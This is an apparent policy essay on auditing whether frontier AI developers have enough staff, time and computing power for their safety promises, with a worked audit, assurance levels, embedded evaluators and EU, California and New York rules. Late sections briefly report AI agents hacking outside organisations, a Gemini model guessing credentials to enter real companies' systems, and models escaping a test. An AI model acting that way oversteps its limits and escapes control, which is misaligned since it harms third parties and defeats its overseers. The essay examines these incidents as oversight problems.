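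Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. Apollo has deceptive models in mind, but the approach also suits claims about staffing. An auditor could test the claim "Two virologists will have no other duties for four weeks before each major release" and find it false, whereas "We have a strong biology team" is too vague to check.

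### Eight kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence an auditor could demand. In each column, 1 is best for the auditor (cheapest, least confidential or hardest to fake) and 8 is worst. The ranks are rough judgements and would change with the quality of a developer's records.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Cost | Confidentiality | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-call rosters | Who should answer an alarm at each hour | 1 | 2 | 7 |
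| Staff assignments by promise | Whom the developer counts toward each promise | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Time records | How many hours the work really took | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Dated test logs | When each test ran, and on which checkpoint | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Private staff interviews | What staff skipped, and which requests managers refused | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Computing ledgers | How much computing power a team requested, received and used | 6 | 8 | 4 |
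| Unannounced drills | Whether responders answer and can stop the work | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated samples of tests | Whether reported tests produce the reported results | 8 | 7 | 2 |

The documents that take the least work to produce are the easiest to fake, since a manager can edit a staff list in an afternoon. But if a developer claims that six people spent March on biological tests, their time records, the test logs and the computing ledger should all show it. Falsifying all of them consistently would take much more work and require more people to keep quiet.

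Computing ledgers can reveal a company's training plans, so an auditor could ask for only the safety teams' requests, reservations and use. Those records would have been enough to check whether OpenAI's Superalignment team got the chips it asked for, but a partial ledger cannot show where the missing chips went. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier AI Auditing*, their proposal for outside audits of AI companies, that complete accounting is technically difficult. They expect less thorough audits to take companies' claims about computing largely on trust.

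To check the test results, the auditor should wait until the developer has submitted its list before choosing which tests to repeat. If one in ten reported results were false, repeating 22 randomly chosen tests would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one false result (1 − 0.9^22). Repeating that many full evaluations would be expensive, so the auditor could repeat short tests and inspect only the logs of long ones.

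Interviews are the best way to tell whether a developer had too few staff or assigned them to other work. The auditor can ask employees which promised tests they skipped, what else they were doing that week, and who turned down their requests for help. Employees will answer more freely if their managers do not know who was interviewed.

The first outside assessors to work inside OpenAI have limited access to its staff and internal messages. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four appear able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors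 can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The restrictions may be tolerable for a study of how models behave, but they would be a serious problem in an audit of capacity, because the managers who approve the interviews might be the ones who moved staff or chips away from safety work.

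An auditor does not need to collect all eight kinds of evidence for every promise. The auditor could reasonably request the documents that are easy to obtain for all of them, then use drills and repeated tests on a random sample and on any promise whose documents disagree.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer has four weeks between a near-final checkpoint and a planned release. It has promised to red-team the model, evaluate it for dangerous abilities and respond to serious incidents at any hour. It gives the auditor a list of seven red-teamers, ten evaluators and six incident responders.

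The auditor begins with the work each promise needs. Time records from earlier releases show that red-teaming takes 24 person-weeks and evaluation takes 36. The last serious incident occupied six people for two weeks, or 12 person-weeks. On paper the developer has enough people for each promise:

- Red-teaming: 7 people × 4 weeks = 28 person-weeks, a coverage ratio of 1.17.
- Evaluation: 10 people × 4 weeks = 40 person-weeks, a ratio of 1.11.
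- Incident response: 6 people × 2 weeks = 12 person-weeks, a ratio of 1.

The three lists have 23 entries but name only 18 people. Four of the six responders are also on the testing teams, two on each. The company's only virologist is on both the red-teaming and evaluation lists.

Each of those two promises needs three weeks of the virologist's time, but the virologist has only four weeks in total, so the ratio of available to required time is 0.67. Time records show that before the last release the virologist spent three weeks on evaluation and one on red-teaming. If the auditor divides the virologist's time the same way, red-teaming has 25 person-weeks instead of 28, and evaluation has 39 instead of 40. Both totals are still above what the promises need, so an auditor who checked only totals would miss that red-teaming gets just one of the three virologist weeks it requires.

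Next, the auditor checks the computing ledger. The evaluation needs 40,000 chip-hours, and the developer has reserved 50,000. Before the last release, however, managers took back 14,000 reserved hours to train another model, so part of this reserve was, in banking terms, encumbered. If they do so again, 36,000 hours will remain for the 40,000 needed, a ratio of 0.9.

Finally, the auditor triggers an unannounced drill on a Saturday night. Five of the six responders answer. The sixth, who worked full-time on incidents, moved to another team two months earlier but is still on the roster. Five people can supply 10 person-weeks in two weeks, a ratio of 0.83.

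To see what a surge would do, the auditor assumes that a serious incident occupies two people from each testing team for two of the four weeks before the release. Each team then loses four person-weeks.

| | Red-teaming | Pre-deployment evaluation | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's claimed ratio | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1 |
| Staff ratio after checks | 1.04 overall, 0.33 for virology | 1.08 | 0.83 |
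| Staff ratio in a surge | 0.88 overall, 0.33 for virology | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Other finding | One virologist counted twice | Computing ratio of 0.9 | Roster two months out of date |
| Verdict | Cannot keep the promise in full, even without an incident | Enough staff without an incident, but no protected computing power | Cannot match its last response |

The remedies differ. The developer could hire a virologist on contract for two weeks, or give its own virologist two more weeks before the release. Because management had diverted the computing power, the company would have to stop other teams from taking it back, and hiring evaluators would not help. The incident team needs one trained replacement and a roster that somebody keeps up to date.

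The surge would leave red-teaming three person-weeks short and evaluation one person-week short. Each team could catch up in less than a week once the responders returned to their usual work. A written rule that postpones the release whenever an incident takes testers away could therefore replace part of the staff reserve. The rule would cost less than keeping several specialists idle, but it would work only if the company followed it even when a competitor was about to launch.

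The verdicts depend on the estimate of how much work is needed. If a proper evaluation took 45 person-weeks instead of 36, its staff ratio without an incident would be 0.87 instead of 1.08. The auditor can verify whether the developer has the capacity for its own plan, but other experts have to judge whether the plan is good enough.

### How much confidence an audit gives

Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, he and his colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. The levels cover safety and security in general, so the table lists the evidence most relevant to capacity.

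| Level | Duration | Evidence about capacity | What an audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, list of key staff | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Computing allocations, sample logs, interviews across teams, repeated tests | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
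| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed computing accounts, access to any decision and to internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, rewards for reporting hidden computing | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

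An AAL-1 audit would probably accept the staff lists in the worked example, but an AAL-2 audit would find most of the problems. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the minimum for frontier AI in general and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 would be very difficult to achieve and AAL-4 infeasible.

An audit of capacity need not follow these levels exactly. Unannounced inspections appear only at AAL-4, alongside checks for tampering with computer hardware, but an auditor needs no new technology to page six people on a Saturday night. Adding such a drill to an AAL-2 audit would cost little more and make the roster much harder to fake.

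Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This is particularly important for staffing: the verdict on the worked example should expire if the virologist resigns or the developer shortens the four-week window. Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if developers adopted the proposal. That is a reason to seek other opinions on the cost and the recommended levels, though Brundage and colleagues are fairly candid about the limits of each level.

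### Auditors inside the company

A developer could check its own capacity between outside audits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a team led by a chief audit executive who reports directly to the board. The board would approve the team's plan, and the auditors could examine models, surrounding systems such as monitoring and incident response, and governance (who makes decisions and who oversees them).

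Gomez and colleagues expect audits of models to be the most expensive, to slow releases the most and to go out of date the fastest. Model audits also need scarce AI safety specialists, so a thorough internal audit could take people away from the tests being audited. Governance audits need few such specialists and stay valid for longer. Comparing staff lists with time records is mostly this cheaper governance work, although the findings would go out of date sooner than a review of a company's committees because staffing changes more often.

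Gomez and colleagues discuss audit schedules from annual to continuous. They cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, or about three times a year, so an annual audit could miss two releases. A monthly coverage ratio, like the one banks report, would give the board time to act before the next release.

Internal auditors can see confidential records with less risk of a leak, but the company employs them. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give credible assurance on its own. Internal and outside audits work well together, because an internal team could keep the monthly figures and an outside auditor could check a sample of them. Gomez and colleagues also suggest a mixed team of employees and outside specialists.

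### What staff can report

Employees often know about a shortage before any auditor does. Anthropic has published a policy that lets its staff report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, using software from an outside company, NAVEX. Research partners and evaluation organisations can apparently use the channel too. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that the channel does not cover all misconduct or violations of law. Anthropic says it handles the rest under other policies.

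Such a channel is poorly suited to reporting understaffing. Anthropic does not promise a particular number of evaluators in its policy, so an employee who sees that the team is too small may have no breach to report until a test is late or incomplete. Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a small team. If a company has one virologist and somebody reports that virology tests are behind schedule, managers can easily guess who reported it.

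A developer could solve the first problem by letting staff report when they have two promised jobs in the same weeks, or when a manager refuses resources that a safety plan requires. An auditor could protect specialists in small teams by receiving the reports directly and asking several people about the problem without revealing who raised it. The number of reports would be hard to interpret, since a lack of them may mean that the team has enough people or that nobody trusts the channel.

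### METR's terms in 2026

METR's 2026 reviews are a useful example of how outsiders can work with confidential information, although they did not audit staffing. In a pilot in February and March, METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a questionnaire and received non-public information about their models and how the companies used and monitored them. It wrote a private report for each company, then one public report. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft of it a week before publication.

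Until it approved the use of its information, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR admits that it offered this option partly because it needed good relations with the companies. A silent exit would be particularly damaging in an audit of capacity, because a company could leave as soon as the auditor found a shortage. The auditor should announce at the start which companies are taking part.

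OpenAI had more control over METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol that summer. OpenAI supplied updated answers to the questionnaire, but METR worked under the company's usual confidentiality and approval terms. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of that check. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the review as robust formal oversight.

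For its autumn work at Anthropic, METR negotiated a valuable safeguard, the right to disclose that the company had redacted non-public information and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also publicly disagreed with part of the company's assessment.

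A capacity auditor should insist on the same right. Readers could then distinguish a developer that had enough staff from one that had refused to show its records. Brundage and colleagues go further, suggesting that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company denies access without a good reason. In a capacity audit, the auditor could exclude from the calculation any staff whose assignments the developer will not let them verify.

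### Relabelled staff and small, skilled teams

A developer could rename 30 product engineers "safety engineers" the week before an audit, but the auditor could soon tell from time records and private interviews whether their work had changed. It is harder to check whether people who have moved to safety work can do it. Nuclear plants use licences for this, but a red-teamer doesn't need one, so the staffing plan should state the qualifications for each position. The auditor could then ask each person to explain or repeat a test they had supposedly completed.

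Even a careful headcount is a poor measure of quality. Four excellent hackers may find more vulnerabilities than 20 mediocre ones, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. But even excellent hackers need time, and they cannot attack a model again after repairs if the company has already moved them to other work. The auditor should count person-weeks to find promises that the developer cannot keep, then judge quality separately.

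An auditor could measure the quality of a red team's work by planting ten known weaknesses in a test copy of the safeguards and counting how many the team finds. An auditor could also review the tests themselves, as the AI research organisation Transluce agreed to do at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's plans to work onsite for six weeks and examine the scope and quality of the company's own alignment evaluations.

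A finding that a developer has enough staff could also give customers a false sense of security. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. The auditor should therefore name the promises, release and dates that the finding covers, and avoid calling a developer "safe" just because it has enough testers.

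### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to protect some of the evidence. Anthropic told METR that it made its redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

Other industries handle secrets of similar value. During a merger, for example, companies may let a small "clean team" study confidential records in a secure room and report only its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens.

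Publishing the coverage ratio would reveal very little to competitors. They could learn from a computing ratio of 0.9 that a developer was 10% short of its plan, but not whether it had reserved 36,000 chip-hours or 36 million. Protecting trade secrets is therefore a good reason to keep the ledger private, but a weak one for refusing an audit or withholding the result.

These protections also take staff time, as Charnock and colleagues point out. If an audit took two person-weeks from the red team in the worked example, the team's ratio would fall from 1.04 to 0.96, so the audit itself would cause a shortage. The auditor should do interviews and document checks outside the weeks before a release. A dedicated liaison could answer most questions without interrupting the testers.

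### Auditors who depend on the companies

An auditor that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected how strongly it objected to redactions. In some cases it also left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. One reader commented that METR needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but few readers could have detected the effect otherwise.

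The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, would bar frontier companies from owning or governing the organisations that evaluate them. Evaluators would keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies and refuse any payment that depended on their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also rules out evaluators that own shares in the company.

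Anthropic's partnership with Accenture may be hard to reconcile with the letter. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a large commercial partnership with Anthropic. It may still do careful work, especially because its evaluation team belongs to a specialist unit. But readers would have more reason to trust its verdict on Anthropic's staffing if a firm without such ties had checked it.

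A fixed fee removes only part of the pressure, because the auditor may still hope for another contract. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage and colleagues note that such limits may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers. A firm with five equal clients and no other work would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to find ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the companies under audit.

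Some critics worry about bias in the other direction. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many consider AI a potential catastrophe. Such views can influence an audit of capacity less than a judgement about catastrophic risk, since anyone with access to the same time records can repeat the arithmetic.

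A company may also give auditors less access than its leaders promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September. Apollo did secure the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so readers can at least learn what its six staff could not examine during their four months at the company.

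### Finding enough auditors

Demand for auditors is likely to grow, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Many people with the right expertise already work for developers or own shares in them, and others are busy testing models. If METR's staff spent time checking rosters, they would have less time for evaluations that few others can do.

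Capacity audits would need fewer of these experts than model tests would. Suppose four auditors need eight weeks to examine one developer, or 32 person-weeks. Auditing the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index twice a year would take 576 person-weeks, or about 13 people working full-time. Accountants could reconcile the staff lists, time records and computing ledgers. If they did half the work, the audits would require only six or seven AI specialists, mainly to judge qualifications, repeat tests and design realistic drills.

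## Does the law require enough capacity, and can regulators check it?

European rules come closest to requiring enough capacity for safety work. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to give their evaluators adequate staff, time and computing power, although the code sets no minimum number of people or chips. California and New York require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, even if the developers promise little in them.

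### The EU code's rules on resources

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as models helping people make weapons or escaping human control. The code is a voluntary way to comply. Its rules on resources are in the chapter on safety and security, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Under this chapter, a developer's management must oversee how much staff, money, information and computing power go to the people responsible for systemic risks. The amounts must be "appropriate for the systemic risks", which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. The rules for evaluation teams are more specific:

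- People: the team needs "adequate staffing" and must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger. A relevant PhD or three years' work in the field would indicate this.
- Time: evaluators need enough to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Computing power: the budget must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
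- Access: evaluators should be able to test the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, study its internal workings.
- Engineering support: somebody must be available to find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

Outside evaluators must also get adequate time and resources. They have usually had three to 15 business days with new models, which is less than the code's example. This does not necessarily break the code, since a narrow or familiar test can take less time.

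A developer could also allow 20 business days and still provide far too little capacity. If an evaluation needs 60 person-weeks, as in the earlier examples, one evaluator working for those four weeks would supply only four person-weeks, a coverage ratio of 0.07. Finishing in that time would take 15 evaluators. Only the vaguer requirement of adequate staffing prevents a developer from assigning only one evaluator.

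### When no evaluator is available

The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or if the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then explain why it had no outside evaluator and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

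It is reasonable to exempt a developer that cannot find outside evaluators, but the exemption makes outside testing least likely when several developers need the same few specialists. A developer can also make a shortage worse by offering evaluators little time or poor access, then reporting that none accepted. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, should therefore ask what terms the developer offered.

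It also matters who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on this question. Strict requirements would exclude weak evaluators but make it easier for a developer to find that nobody is suitable.

Developers may take outside evaluators' word that they have enough staff. An evaluator who wants the contract has a reason to say yes.

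### What developers must tell the AI Office

Developers that follow the code send the AI Office a Model Report, which must describe the access and other resources that internal and outside evaluators received. This could give the AI Office the available capacity, which is one half of the coverage ratio, but it would also need to know how much work the tests required.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, too late for the AI Office to question the staffing before release. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it first provides an interim version, which does not have to describe the evaluators' resources. The AI Office might therefore not learn that a test was rushed until three weeks after the public started using the model.

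The public may learn less, because the code does not require developers to publish their full frameworks and Model Reports. Developers agree only to publish summaries of them "as necessary".

### Who signed, and what a signature means

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

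Mistral signed the code, which requires signatories to adopt a safety framework and notify the AI Office of it, but the Future of Life Institute found that the company had no such framework. Mistral may have given the AI Office a document that the public cannot see, or it may not have kept its commitment.

Signing the code makes it simpler for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, according to its invitation to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance in another way. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but it must still comply with the Act.

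Breaking the code is therefore not an offence in itself. To fine a developer for understaffing, the Commission would probably have to show that the shortage led the developer to assess or reduce risks inadequately. A signatory that gave two evaluators three days to do their work would find it hard to argue that its assessment was adequate.

### The Commission's powers since August

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

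An additional regulation, in force since August 10, sets the rules for these evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows the Commission to request a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators are doing. These rights are much stronger than those METR or Apollo Research obtained by negotiation.

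However, access to a model does not show how many people tested it. To find out, the Commission would need records of staff assignments, working hours and computing use, which it could seek through a request for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of the whole enforcement system. If the answers are insufficient, or an expert panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

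According to its AI Act help desk, the European Commission prefers to start with less formal "technical compliance dialogues". These may work well for a developer that underestimated its workload and wants advice, but they are less suitable when management has refused to give a safety team its promised resources, because the people in the dialogue may be the ones who refused.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

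The Commission announced on September 1 that it had sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The requests covered security, testing by independent outside evaluators and monitoring after release, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). The answers on testing could show how much time evaluators had, but the Commission has not published them.

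In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

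Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission is preparing formal proceedings, which could open in December or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Google disclosed a similar incident on September 18. One of its Gemini models had entered three real companies' systems during a hacking test, partly by guessing credentials. The reports of planned proceedings do not mention Google.

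According to Soares, the Commission has also found that OpenAI did not submit a report the AI Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. OpenAI may have lacked the staff to prepare the report, missed the incident's importance, or decided that no report was due. The Commission could find out by asking who knew about the incident and what they were working on that week.

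### Does the law cover tests inside a company?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's research exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the summer's incidents. The models caused harm while their developers were testing them, and the Act mainly regulates products. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that using the AI Office's powers over unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

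The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that a developer's duties apply from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement. Bloomberg's sources also thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the duties begin with pretraining, a developer must assess the risk that a model will escape a test as well as the risks to future customers.

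The exemption is most likely to matter for models that never reach the market, such as the research model involved in the Hugging Face breach. If the exemption covers such models, a developer could have too few people to contain them and still comply with the Act. Evaluators' resources are easier to check for a model that does reach the market, because the developer has to describe them in its Model Report even though the tests took place earlier.

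Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission already has the legal powers it needs. He wants clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", backed by fines, rather than a ban on research.

### California and New York enforce the developer's own words

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

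New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to "publish and comply with" a framework, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. A late amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

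| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, time and computing power | "Adequate"; 20 business days as an example | No minimum | No minimum |
| Must a large developer follow its own framework? | Yes, if it signed the code | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | 72 hours |
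| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforced by | European Commission | Attorney General | New state office and Attorney General |

California requires a developer's framework to describe its governance, cybersecurity and incident response system, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The developer does not have to employ a particular number of responders. A developer that promises only to red-team each model before release could keep that promise by having one person test it for an afternoon. A promise that four specialists will test each model for four weeks would give the Attorney General a specific number of staff and amount of time to check.

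In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The dispute over the framework's ambiguous wording shows how hard it can be to enforce a company's own rules, because a court would first have to decide what the company had promised. The dispute concerned a decision about safeguards, so it is weak evidence about whether the law can expose a staff shortage.

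California collects some information in private. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Sidley's copy of the bill. The office must begin publishing annual anonymised incident reports by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Because these reports won't name companies, outsiders will struggle to match an incident with a company's staffing.

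### Reporting deadlines also need staff

Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved. California generally allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

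Once New York's law is in effect, a single breach could require three reports to three authorities in just over two weeks. The first report to the EU has to cover the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The people who know these details are often the ones trying to stop the incident.

Suppose the first reports take 60 hours of work, half of which only the responders can do. In the earlier example, a team of 16 supplied 560 hours a week against a need of 504. The reports would add 30 hours to that need, leaving 26 to spare and lowering the coverage ratio from 1.11 to 1.05. The team could still handle one incident, but two would put it even further behind than in the earlier example.

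A common report could reduce this work. New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk. The EU code requires developers to give incident reporting enough resources for the severity of the incident, so a signatory cannot easily excuse a late report by saying its staff were too busy.

### Could enforcement make developers promise less?

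A company that can be fined for breaking a published promise has a reason to publish a weaker one. Suppose keeping a promise in full would cost a developer $5 million a year. If breaking it carried a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty would be $100,000. Rewriting the promise would cost almost nothing. A company that cared only about money would therefore rewrite the promise, or break it if it couldn't rewrite it.

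The EU's fines are larger. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, and a 10% chance of paying that maximum would cost it $150 million on average. Keeping the promise would then be much cheaper than breaking it. Rewriting the promise would also help less than in California, where the developer's own framework largely determines what the state can enforce. In the EU, the code requires a state-of-the-art framework, and the duty to reduce systemic risks comes from the Act.

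Anthropic's recent changes fit the theory in some ways. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the company dropped its promise to pause. It also has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer with two documents could put modest promises in the one that regulators enforce and keep its more ambitious goals in the other.

Developers were already weakening their promises before California passed its law in September 2025. Competition led OpenAI to loosen its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May. After dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic gave outsiders a larger role in reviewing its Risk Reports. These changes show that competition can weaken promises even when no law enforces them, and that a company may strengthen one part of a policy after the policy becomes enforceable.

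It is unclear whether the laws have made developers promise less, partly because they cover most of the leading developers and so leave researchers without a good comparison group. California's fines are probably too small to matter much on their own, but a finding that a company broke the law could embarrass it, particularly before a stock market listing.

SB 53 will at least make it easier to notice when large developers weaken their commitments. They have to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days and give a short reason. Researchers could use these notices to count how often a company cuts the number, length or frequency of its tests. If a company replaces a commitment to 20 days of testing with one to "appropriate" testing and says it needs flexibility, readers can ask whether it still has enough staff for 20 days.

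### Can the regulators do the checking?

The AI Office's AI safety unit had only about 40 people in September 2026, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the unit and 200 in total implementing the Act. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, they praised the AI Office's staff but warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following the latest developments in AI.

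The drafters assumed that the rules on systemic risk would apply to between five and 15 companies. By the earlier estimate, an audit of one company's staff, time and computing power takes 32 person-weeks. The calculation below assumes two such audits a year for each company, plus one full model evaluation, which takes 60 person-weeks. Each member of staff works 46 weeks a year.

| Companies covered | Work needed | Share of 40 people's time | Share of 100 people's time |
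|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 620 person-weeks | 34% | 13% |
| 15 | 1,860 person-weeks | 101% | 40% |

With 15 companies, the work would slightly exceed the current unit's capacity, not counting time spent reading Model Reports, following up incidents or preparing fines. The shortfall is probably larger, because some of the unit's 40 staff are likely to be lawyers or managers who cannot evaluate a model. Audits alone would take about half of the unit's time. The AI Office could therefore check staffing at every company or evaluate a few models thoroughly, but it could not do both for all 15.

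The Commission could bring in independent experts, but many of the best already test models for developers. Hiring more staff is also slow. The code's drafters contrasted the Commission's recruitment with the UK AI Security Institute's, which used headhunters, paid technical staff far more than is usual in government and hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute has no AI regulation to enforce, so it can supply expertise but cannot demand a company's staffing records. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, which might let the Commission combine its enforcement powers with the institute's expertise.

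Three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued in an open letter in November that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The AI Office could start with the incidents it is already asking about and request the on-call rosters for the days when OpenAI received its alerts, the responders' other assignments, and any refused requests for help. A few investigators could read those records within weeks. The records would help establish whether OpenAI had too few people on duty, or had enough and let the tests continue.
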